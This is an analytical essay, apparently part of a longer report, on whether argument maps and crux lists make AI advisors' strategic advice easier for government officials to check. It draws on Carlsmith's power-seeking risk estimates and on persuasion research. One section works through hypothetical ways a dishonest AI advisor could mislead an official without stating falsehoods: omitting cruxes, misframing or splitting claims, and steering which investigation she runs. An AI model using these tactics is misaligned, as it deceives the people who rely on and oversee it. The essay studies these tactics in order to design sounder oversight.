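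In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that trusted advisors could help governments and the public coordinate against dangers such as runaway AI progress. The advisors would need reliable methods for finding the truth and enough common ground for people and other advisors to trust their reasoning. Goldhaber assumes that the advice will be good, but he acknowledges that it may be too hard to validate. He also expects many groups to claim that their AI is truthful, whether or not it is. He does not propose a particular format, but maps with named cruxes might help with both problems, because two governments could investigate the same claim without trusting each other's advisors.

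The Future of Life Foundation ran a competition for tools and methods that make reasoning easy to scrutinise, with case studies that included the origins of COVID-19. One entry, HowTruthful, gives each statement its own page, which lists the claims for and against it. A language model can turn a long text into such pages, but the user rates each statement from 1 to 5. Every statement starts at 3, "debatable", which makes it harder for an advisor to pass off a doubtful claim as settled. Users also choose which AI system drafts the map, because the designer worried that people would suspect a single built-in system of hidden bias. But because every statement starts with the same rating, the user still has to find the cruxes.

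### What the official still has to judge

Suppose that the ministry adopts the whole requirement and the advisor complies. The official's remaining judgment then has four parts.

| Part of the judgment | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|
| The answers to the cruxes | Do outside reviewers catch dangerous faults that developers miss? |
| The soundness of the links | If reviewers found serious faults in last year's trial, will they find them in frontier models? |
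| The completeness of the list | Does anything else, on the map or missing from it, matter as much? |
| The weighing of values | How much delay is the added safety worth? |

The requirement plainly shrinks only her task of answering the cruxes, since she checks a few claims instead of all of them.

An argument map shows which claims are meant to support which others, but the reader still has to judge whether they do. For example, a trial result might be true and the claim it supports false, if the trial used older and simpler models. The advisor could add the premise "what held in the trial will hold for frontier models", which turns the doubt about the link into a claim someone can check. But the reader would still have to judge whether the premises, with this one added, support the conclusion.

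Ought's judges had trouble noticing missing evidence even in short arguments. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Under one set of cut-offs, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. The experts who wrote rebuttals could not easily help, because the rules allowed them only to quote from the review, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing.

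Checking that the list is complete is even harder to delegate. A statistician who sees only the claim about the trial cannot tell the official that the map leaves out a better option, such as a three-month review for the riskiest models. Someone has to think about the whole decision to notice that, which is the work the official had hoped to avoid. Linchpin analysis has the same limit, because analysts can state only the assumptions they recognise.

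Requiring a map can at least help an official refer questions of values to the right person. Once the claim that the added safety is worth the delay has its own box, the official can pass it to the minister. Vasileiou and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people set the goals and values and the AI system connects claims to evidence. The minister still has just as much to decide, although the choice is easier to see.

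Proponents can accept all of this and reply that even a partial reduction is better than trusting a memo. The reader of a memo faces the same four judgments, but they aren't separated, and she often makes none of them. An official who can settle two factual claims she would otherwise have taken on trust has gained something, even if the links, the list and the values are as hard to judge as before.

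The reply holds only if confirming two claims does not make her careless about the rest. The checking must also be worth her time. Vasileiou and colleagues treat as an open question whether inspecting and correcting an AI system's arguments takes longer than working without the system.

The value of a crux list also depends on how good the list is. Suppose an advisor's case contains 60 claims, exactly one is false in a way that would reverse the recommendation, and the official has time to check three. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the false one. If the advisor picks three cruxes for her, her chance equals the chance that the false claim is on the list. Even a list that includes it only 30% of the time would make her six times as likely to find it. But an advisor that included it only 2% of the time, through poor self-knowledge or by design, would leave her worse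 off than picking at random.

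## The case that strategic judgment does not fit in a map

The example of 60 claims assumed that exactly one false claim would reverse the recommendation. Critics of argument maps doubt that strategic advice often contains such a claim. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made their case in May 2026 in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*. He hears about many projects to map arguments, often through grant applications, and explains why he always turns them down.

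Alexander's main objection is that people almost never argue from a set of premises to a conclusion that follows from them. Filling in the missing steps of his lockdown example adds many more circles to the map. He thinks the larger map is still misleading, because its conclusion should be a probability but the diagram makes it look proven. He also expects people who use maps to learn to attack one link, name a fallacy and consider the whole argument refuted.

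An argument that textbooks call a fallacy can be sensible. Alexander knows little about conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones's arguments about the Sandy Hook school shooting, but he rejects them because Jones is generally so unreliable. This is technically an ad hominem argument, but Alexander considers it a useful shortcut.

His most relevant example for strategic advice comes from a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The panel's closest thing to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument that AI progress will become explosive, while others distrust such arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. This disagreement does not come from a factual error by either group.

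Alexander is generalising from about a dozen failed projects, without a controlled test. The day after his post, someone launched a debate-mapping site. He linked to it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 432* but said he hadn't tried it, "because it won't work".

Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, answered in a post that Claude had rewritten in Alexander's style. Joyce argues that the questions behind "lockdowns hurt the economy" are what a good map records, each with its own evidence and objections. The Society Library uses more than 20 kinds of link, including "presupposes" and "makes less probable", and can attach probabilities to claims. Joyce compares a map to a trial record, which serves the judge and jury more than the lawyers. The post lists a senator, a mediator and OpenAI's policy team among the people who have asked for the library's help, but gives no evidence that any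 of them made better decisions as a result.

Joyce also concedes that people often disagree about frames rather than facts, and that a debate usually turns on how much weight each type of evidence deserves. Those two points are most of the premises Alexander needs to argue against mapping strategic advice.

### Which objections apply to an AI advisor

Several of Alexander's points concern only public debate. He says that a debating app needs many users and few people go online hoping for a careful argument. A ministry needs only one reader, and it can require the map. He also calls mapping an inefficient way to persuade people, but the official wants to check the advice, and a map may help her do that even if it leaves her unpersuaded.

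He adds that no such method has caught on in two thousand years of arguing. That may be partly because maps take a lot of work to draw. AI systems are reducing that work. People drew the Diablo Canyon map by hand, but Joyce reports that the Society Library now uses automation to build maps ten times the size.

His points about facts and fallacies apply more strongly to an AI advisor than to people arguing online. A capable advisor will rarely state a plain falsehood or make a textbook error in logic, so an official who looks for these may find nothing wrong with bad advice. The advisor is more likely to have given true claims the wrong weight.

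### When many weak reasons add up

Suppose the official starts with odds of 10 to 1 against outside review making models safer. The advisor then lists ten weak signs that review does make them safer. One is that a former employee of a developer has criticised its internal tests, and another is that two developers have lobbied unusually hard against the rule. If each sign multiplies the odds in favour by 1.5, all ten multiply them by about 58, which raises the probability from 9% to 85%.

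| Signs she accepts | Probability that review makes models safer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 85% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 5 | 43% |

If she supports the rule whenever the claim is more likely than not, she would have to reject five of the ten signs before changing her mind, so no single sign is a crux. If an advisor listed three of them as cruxes, checking those three could not change her decision.

A weak point in the case is that multiplying the odds assumes the ten signs are independent. If most of them trace back to the same few disgruntled employees, they might provide only as much evidence as four independent signs, and the probability would be 34%. Whether the signs are largely independent is therefore a crux, but an advisor that picks its cruxes from the ten signs will miss it because it concerns the signs as a group.

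Analogies are hard to break into separate premises for a similar reason. The official may trust outside review because it has worked in aviation. A map can include the premise "frontier models resemble aircraft in the ways that matter", but nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which ways matter and how close the resemblance has to be. Someone who knows both industries may judge this reliably without being able to name a single difference that would change their mind.

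The same is true of trust in a source. An official who has dealt with a trade association for years may discount its warning that developers will leave the country. She could add the claim "the association exaggerates" to the map, but that claim rests on dozens of past dealings that she could not list and that an AI advisor may know nothing about.

### Problems that depend on how someone describes them

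Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made an older version of the objection in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or winning a game of chess, with the "wicked" problems of public policy. A planner cannot fully state a wicked problem before thinking about solutions, because each explanation of the problem already suggests a remedy. For example, a city should hire more police if street crime results from having too few, but not if it results from a lack of opportunity. Planners also have no final test of whether a solution worked, and they cannot undo an attempt.

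The ministry's problem is wicked in this sense. The advisor's map assumes that developers release dangerous models because they miss faults. If developers instead know about the faults but release the models to keep up with competitors, the ministry may need a law that makes them liable for harm. The official could test every box under "the ministry should require a six-month outside review" without considering this possibility, because the advisor had already defined the problem when it wrote that top line.

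Rittel did not conclude that people should stop drawing maps. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz had proposed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, an early method for mapping problems of this kind. An IBIS map starts from a question instead of a recommendation. People attach rival answers, called positions, and arguments for and against each one. Anything on the map can prompt a new question. The ministry's map could start with "Why do developers release dangerous models?" and treat missed faults and competition as two positions.

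Starting from a question would fix one fault in the ministry's map. But IBIS does not calculate which position is best, so people still have to decide that by discussion. Rittel wanted to keep the different descriptions of a problem in view, which can give an official more to think about than a single recommendation would.

### A strategic argument in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks a real strategic judgment into premises. The judgment is that AI systems might permanently take power from humanity, and the six premises are about what will happen by 2070. They concern systems that surpass the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

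Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, then asked people to review the report and give their own estimates. Twelve of them, including Ben Garfinkel and Eli Lifland, agreed to publish their reviews. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract for reviews by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median superforecaster estimate for each premise.

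| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
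| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. He calls this estimate unstable and reports that low and high probabilities for the premises give results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The twelve reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

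Lifland and Garfinkel each put numbers on six explicit premises, and Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's. Settling any one premise would not bring their totals close together. They differ most on how hard it is to build safe systems, where Lifland's figure is five times as high. If Garfinkel adopted that figure and kept his others, his total would rise only from 0.4% to 2%. The rest of the gap comes from smaller disagreements on the other five premises.

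Carlsmith found the same pattern in his disagreement with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who gave the highest estimate. Carlsmith said he was somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many separate things, "and this adds up".

Some disagreements are concentrated in fewer premises. David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate, put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would be about 0.7%, roughly 30,000 times higher. In this case, a reader can use the map to find the claims that matter.

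Carlsmith also reports two doubts that are not tied to any single premise. He has a sense that very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and he notes that the people he discusses the subject with, many of them friends and colleagues, mostly worry about it already. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, so a reader who checks each premise against the evidence for it will not see everything that went into its probability.

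In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, Soares and Carlsmith also choose different analogies for how governments would respond to a serious AI accident. Soares points to COVID-19, which in his view cost $10 trillion and still did not lead countries to ban dangerous virus research. Carlsmith finds this fairly compelling, but thinks the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, is also instructive. Neither disputes what happened in the other's example, but they differ on how closely each one resembles the case of AI, and that judgment affects the probability of the fourth and fifth premises.

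### How long chains lower the total

Dividing an argument into steps can also change the answer. Five steps with a 90% probability each give

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

and at 80% each the total is about 0.33. If the steps really are that uncertain, even given the earlier ones, the low total is correct. The worry is that people dislike giving any step a very high probability, so that adding steps lowers the total whether or not the added steps are doubtful. Ten extra steps at 99% each, as a commenter points out in *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, reduce it to about 90% of what it was.

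In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him roughly even odds at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Anything that carried him through the early stages, such as skill as a campaigner, would also have helped him in the later ones, so the later stages should have had probabilities much higher than 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

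Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures. As a test, Soares estimated the same risk twice and got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he knew about the effect and was trying to avoid it.

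Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. His report includes a version with three premises, which also gives about 5%, but he doubts that this does much to remove the bias because he was used to thinking in six premises. He also warns that using very few premises can hide how many conditions a conclusion depends on. In his reply to Soares, he gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone assessing this prediction should break it into parts. He thinks choosing the right number of steps takes judgment about the particular argument, and that an underlying cause should become a premise if it makes several steps more likely.

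The dispute continues among people who know about the fallacy. Max Harms, also of MIRI, criticises a blogger who estimated a 2.6% risk of AI catastrophe by multiplying probabilities for five stages. The blogger had argued that each probability already assumed the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms answers that stating this assumption does not ensure that the later probabilities were adjusted enough, and that the five stages leave out other routes to catastrophe.

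The ministry's advisor can therefore affect the conclusion through how many boxes it draws, even if it has no wish to mislead. The official can check for this by asking for a direct estimate of the conclusion and comparing it with the product of the probabilities for each step. For example, the superforecasters' median figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their estimate for all six together was 1%. Medians from a group need not multiply exactly, so this does not prove an error, but a fivefold gap is a reason to ask what the steps leave out.

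She can also ask for a chain that leads to the opposite conclusion. Soares sketches one in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is only 22.5% likely. An advisor that accepted both this chain and Carlsmith's would put survival at 22.5% and catastrophe at 5%, leaving 72.5% unaccounted for. Carlsmith objects that survival does not strictly require all three conditions. The official can examine that claim, which she would not have seen in either chain alone.

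### What people did with earlier maps of AI strategy

Researchers had already tried to map this subject as a whole. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019) announced a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that shows how the field's disputed hypotheses relate to each other. They hoped it would help researchers find and discuss their disagreements, but cautioned that it did not break the arguments down completely.

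The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, built on their diagram from 2021 and tried to add probabilities. Its members found that they needed to represent both how strong an argument is and what it implies. For example, an argument about how much computing power AI needs has implications for when powerful systems will arrive. Software that displayed conflicting arguments well could not calculate the dates, and the software they used for calculations was poor at representing conflicting models.

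The clearest uses of these maps were in further research. Cottier and Shah's diagram became the starting point for MTAIR. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and marks the ones it examines, so readers can see which parts of the argument its evidence covers. This supports the proponents' point that a map helps people divide up work. It is harder to find a government or company decision that any of these maps changed.

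### A box for the overall weighing

Defenders of maps have a good answer to much of this. If a recommendation depends on an overall judgment, the advisor can put that judgment on the map as a separate claim. For the ten weak signs, the claim would be "taken together, these signs multiply the odds by about 58". The official can then try lower figures. If the figure is below 10, the claim that review makes models safer is no longer more likely than not, so the combined claim is a crux even though none of the ten signs is.

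If a recommendation depends mainly on last year's trial, she should ask a statistician to review it. If it depends mainly on how the evidence was weighed, checking individual facts will tell her little, and she would do better to give the same evidence to two experienced colleagues and ask each separately how strong it is.

Even with the box, anyone who wants to assess the figure of 58 has to consider all ten signs and how they are related, which is the task the official hoped the map would spare her. Alexander asks whether someone who keeps adding circles to deal with such problems is still benefiting from the map or has started to fight it. The size of the box is also the advisor's own estimate, and an advisor with poor insight into its reasoning may attribute too much of its conclusion to the listed claims and too little to its overall judgment.

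Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave figures for the six premises that multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The difference of 21 percentage points, about a third of his estimate, comes from something outside the six premises. A reader can learn this much by comparing the two numbers, but would have to ask him what that something is.

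## The case that a dishonest advisor can misstate which cruxes matter

Readers can ask Kokotajlo what he had in mind beyond the six premises and expect an honest answer. A misleading advisor has a reason to hide whatever is missing from its map, and the ministry has also asked it to tell the official where to look. On the third view of the requirement, this control over where the official looks is the main danger of a crux list, and the advisor can use it to do a lot of harm without writing anything false.

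### Ways to misstate a crux

The advisor can leave out a crux. The ministry's draft rule requires a review before release, but developers may use a new model internally for months first. If most of the danger arises in those months, the review comes too late. The map has no box about internal use, so an official who checks every box will find nothing wrong.

A dishonest advisor can present an open crux as settled. Suppose its advice on a draft rule depends on the claim that developers will repair the faults that reviewers report. The advisor might say that every developer in last year's trial repaired every reported fault. That could be true and still leave the crux open if those developers had volunteered for the trial, because the rule would also cover developers who hadn't, and the draft doesn't require anyone to repair anything.

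A dishonest advisor can replace a crux with a less important question, such as the risk of overruns. An official who looks into that question can find out how many reviewers the country has and how long each review takes, but she won't learn from this whether the reviewers catch anything.

A dishonest advisor can word a crux so that it resolves in the advisor's favor. "Will outside reviewers report a serious fault in the first year?" has a clear answer, which Dai and colleagues want from a crux. But the answer will almost certainly be yes, because reviewers will report some faults that developers already know about. The ministry needs to know about the faults that developers miss.

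The advisor can also split or merge claims to change how important they seem. It could split "Reviewers catch dangerous faults that developers miss" into three boxes, one each for security faults, dangerous knowledge and deceptive behaviour, so that one doubtful reason looks like three. It could then merge the shortage of reviewers, the overruns and the risk of release abroad into "the rule will face some practical difficulties", which is true but so vague that nobody would investigate it.

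### A careful check of the wrong claim

Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives only a 20% chance that reviewers catch faults that developers miss. With the payoffs used earlier, +10 if they do and −4 if they don't, the expected value of adopting the rule is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2, so the ministry should reject it. The advisor wants the ministry to adopt the rule, so it puts the chance at 90%, which raises the apparent value to 8.6, and names the length of the delay as the crux. As before, a short review adds 1 to the value of adopting the rule and a long one subtracts 1.

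| Choice | Worth on the advisor's figures | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt, and reviews are short | 9.6 | −0.2 |
| Adopt, and reviews are long | 7.6 | −2.2 |
| No review | 0 | 0 |

The official spends a week investigating the delay and gets the right answer. Adopting the rule looks much better than having no review whatever she finds, so she adopts it and the ministry loses. If she had spent the week finding out whether reviewers catch missed faults, she would have adopted the rule only in the one case in five where it works, which would have been worth 2 on average.

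The 90% is the only false figure in this example, and the advisor doesn't need to state it. It could report that reviewers found serious faults in nine of the ten models in last year's trial and let the official infer the 90%. If the ten were older models with faults that are easy to find, she would draw a false conclusion from an accurate report.

An official who calculated the value of information from the advisor's figures would see that they don't match its crux list. Learning the length of the delay is worth nothing, because she would adopt either way, while learning whether reviewers catch faults is worth 0.4. But the advisor can make the figures match the list by exaggerating the harm of a long delay. If it says that a long review would subtract 12 and a short one nothing, at even odds, learning the length is worth 1.7 and learning about the faults only 1.0. The official would find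 it hard to call the figure of 12 false, because the harm of a delay is partly a matter of values.

### What readers miss when branches disappear

This strategy depends on the official not noticing what is missing. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested something similar in *Fault Trees* (1978), using diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. They describe the design and give the numbers in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

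One group saw a full diagram of why a car might not start. It had six branches for named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Two groups of college students saw versions with three of the named causes removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

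If readers noticed what was missing, they should have moved its share to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The last column of the table shows the share they would have given that category if they had agreed with the people who saw the full diagram.

| Readers and the branches removed | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" after the removal | "Other" if readers had allowed for the removal |
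|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The students gave most of the missing share to the causes they could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If the same holds for the ministry, an advisor that leaves out some of the ways the rule could fail will make failure as a whole seem less likely.

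The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people. Experience seems to have helped somewhat. With the same branches missing, students moved about 16% of the missing share to "other" and mechanics about 41%, so even the mechanics overlooked more than half of it. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part, divided between the full and the shortened diagram.

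Forgetting may not explain all of this, because someone who sees no battery branch might reasonably count a flat battery as a problem with the starting system. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing, the ignition system's share more than doubled, while mischief's rose by less than half, which is roughly what reclassifying would produce. When the other three branches were missing instead, the shares of the remaining causes all rose by similar proportions, between 53% and 64%, which looks more like forgetting.

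The experiments also compared readers' estimates with each other, not with repair records, so they don't show which estimates were closest to the truth. They do give good reason to expect that the official will overlook missing boxes. But they compared diagrams only with other diagrams, so they give no reason to think she would have noticed the same gaps in a memo.

### How splitting a claim changes its weight

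Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggest that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event it describes. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

judged probability of H = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

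where s is support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. A vague description brings less evidence to mind than a list of its parts, so the parts can have more support in total than the whole.

Suppose the official's support for "the rule will fail" is 4 and her support for "the rule will work" is 6, so she puts the chance of failure at 40%. If the advisor replaces "the rule will fail" with three ways it could fail, each with a support of 2, the total rises to 6 and her estimate rises to 50%. If the advisor instead splits the reasons it will work, raising their total support from 6 to 9, her estimate drops to 31%. She has learned no new facts in either case, although the lists may have reminded her of facts she already knew.

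The official would not discover this by checking that her probabilities add up. According to *Support Theory*, people's judgments of a hypothesis and its single alternative still sum to 100%. If she puts failure at 31%, she will put success at 69%.

People who assess evidence for a living are also prone to this effect. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) describes an experiment in which decision-makers from large international accounting firms received information about a client and judged how likely various events were. They rated a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was split into four that together meant the same thing. This effect is much larger than the one in the ministry example.

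Splitting a chain of necessary steps can lower the probability assigned to its conclusion, as in the dispute over Carlsmith's estimate, while splitting a list of alternatives raises it. An advisor that knows this can make the rule look better by presenting the case for it as a list of separate benefits and the case against it as a long chain of conditions. There may be no neutral number of boxes for an argument map.

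### When silence gives the advisor away

Economists have studied persuaders who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In one of the best-known results, Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that a sufficiently sceptical reader can force such a persuader to disclose everything.

Suppose reviewers examined ten models, and the advisor knows in how many they found faults that the developers had missed. The advisor wants the rule adopted, and the official can verify any number it gives. If the number is ten, the advisor will report it, so the official can infer from silence that the number is nine or fewer. An advisor whose number is nine will then report it too, so that the official doesn't assume it is lower. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until the official can treat silence as proof that the number is zero.

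The argument depends on the official knowing that the advisor has the number. Suppose instead that she thinks there is a 50% chance that the advisor has seen an audit that settles whether reviewers catch missed faults. She starts from even odds that they do. The advisor will disclose a good audit and hide a bad one. In 100 such cases:

- in 25 the advisor discloses a good audit;
- in 25 it hides a bad one;
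- in 50 it has no audit, and reviewers catch missed faults in half of them.

The official hears nothing in 75 cases, and in 25 of them the reviewers do catch missed faults, so her probability after silence is 33%. That is lower than before but still above 29%, the point below which adopting the rule isn't worthwhile, so an advisor that hides a bad audit gets the rule it wants. She would reject the rule after silence only if she thought there was more than a 60% chance that the advisor had seen an audit.

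An official reading a crux list may not know that a claim is missing. Milgrom's reader has a specific question and sees that nobody has answered it, but an official who has never thought about developers using models internally won't notice that the advisor has left it out. Honest advisors also overlook things, so a missing claim is often just a mistake, which makes deliberate omissions hard to identify.

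### Choosing the investigation

Full disclosure doesn't solve the problem if the advisor can choose what people investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

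With no investigation the judge always acquits. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three innocent defendants in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the result is:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge knows that an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If the judge convicts in such cases, the conviction rate is 60%. (The prosecutor can avoid a tie by making the test very slightly stricter.) The judge is right 70 times out of 100, which is no better than acquitting everyone. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, although nobody lied or hid anything.

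An advisor could do the same to the ministry by naming the right crux and proposing a flawed way to settle it. Suppose the official knows there is only a 20% chance that reviewers catch missed faults. The advisor suggests a trial that always succeeds if reviewers catch them, but also succeeds five times out of eight if they don't, perhaps because the models in the trial have faults that are easy to find. Of 100 such trials, 70 succeed, and reviewers catch missed faults in 20 of those 70. A success therefore raises the chance to 2/7, just enough to justify adopting the rule, so the advisor gets the rule 70% of the time. On average the official gains nothing from this trial, while one that settled the question would have been worth 2.

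Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can choose any investigation. A real advisor has less freedom, since it can recommend only trials that someone can run, and the ministry can order a different one. Their example is still troubling for the crux list, because the judge in it is careful and well informed and makes no mistakes.

### Choosing how to read the record

The advisor can also accept all the existing evidence and still influence how the official interprets it. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study persuaders who propose a model, which is a way to organise past data and predict from them. They assume that people find a model more compelling the more probable it makes the past data, given what they already believed.

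For example, suppose the ministry has a record of nine outside reviews. Reviewers missed a serious fault in each of the first seven and caught one in each of the last two. The official might assume that the reviewers' success rate has stayed the same. If she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, she would estimate a 27% chance that the next review will succeed. This is just below 29%, so she would reject the rule.

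The advisor points out that something may have changed after the seventh review, such as developers giving reviewers fuller access. If so, only the last two reviews are relevant, the chance of success is 75%, and she should adopt the rule. This explanation also fits the record better, because it gives exactly this record a 1 in 24 chance, compared with 1 in 360 if the success rate never changed.

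The advisor may be right, but it decided where to put the change after seeing the results, and it had eight places to choose from. Someone who compares only the fit will miss this. The official could confirm the results of all nine reviews, and even investigate a named crux such as "the last two reviews were successful", without asking whether the access had changed.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that persuaders have to trade off how well a model fits the record against how much it changes beliefs. A model that makes the record look like exactly what the official already expected fits well but gives her little reason to change her mind. It also follows that knowing the true model may not protect people, because when outcomes depend heavily on luck, the true model fits the record poorly and a neat false story can look better.

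They also find that competing persuaders tend to move towards models that fit the data very well, which can leave the audience learning little from it. If a ministry brought in a second advisor with the opposite aim, that advisor might therefore cancel out the evidence instead of clarifying it. They find too that a persuader with several listeners does better by sending each a private message suited to them. An AI advisor could easily write one map for the safety team and another for the trade department.

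All three economic arguments assume idealised readers who assign clear probabilities. They show that an advisor can mislead such readers by choosing what to present, but not how often AI systems would mislead real officials this way.

### What experiments on AI persuasion have tested

AI systems are persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

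The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

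These results give the ministry a reason to ask for a short crux list rather than a map with thousands of boxes, because a short list leaves the advisor less room to persuade through the number of its claims. The official also cannot rely on an instinct for dishonesty. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with aims of their own could sway the people who audit them, though they did not test it.

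When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to help a ministry that has to decide within weeks and cannot easily withdraw a rule after adopting it. But the participants were talking to a stranger in an online survey, and they were asked to give an opinion, not to check the advice. An official who has a week to check the advice and a statistician to help should be harder to mislead.

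None of these comparisons isolates the effect of choosing which issues to raise. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, which was meant to give the humans a better chance, but the AI systems could still choose which considerations to raise. Some of their success may have come from choosing well. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish this from other explanations. Making more claims might persuade people because each one adds something, because people are more likely to hear the one argument that appeals to them, or because a long list of arguments makes a case seem strong.

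According to *Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025), two earlier papers also measured changes in opinion. One tested how AI conversations affected voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland. The other compared models and prompting strategies on British political issues. To test the effect of a misstated crux list, researchers would have to measure something else, such as whether readers spend their time on the wrong claim and then make a worse decision.

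### What a false map leaves on record

People who favour the requirement have a strong reply, which is that the ministry can't avoid this problem by asking for a prose memo instead. A dishonest advisor can leave out internal use, dwell on the delay and propose a weak trial in a memo too, and a reader may find this even harder to notice in thirty fluent pages.

A map at least commits the advisor to fixed statements. In a memo, it might write that developers "have strong incentives to address concerns raised in review", which almost nothing could refute. On a map, it has to put "developers will repair the faults that reviewers report" in a box and mark the claim as settled or open. A lawyer who reads the draft rule can then show that the advisor marked the claim wrongly. If the advisor gave the claim a probability of 90%, it can't later say it warned the ministry that reviewers might catch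 nothing.

A crux list also turns some omissions into false statements. An advisor can leave internal use out of a memo without stating anything false. But if the ministry requires the advisor to confirm that no other claim matters as much as the ones on its list, leaving out internal use makes that confirmation false. This restores some of the force of Milgrom's argument. The official knows that the advisor has read the draft rule, so she has good reason to ask why if someone finds a gap in the rule that the list doesn't mention.

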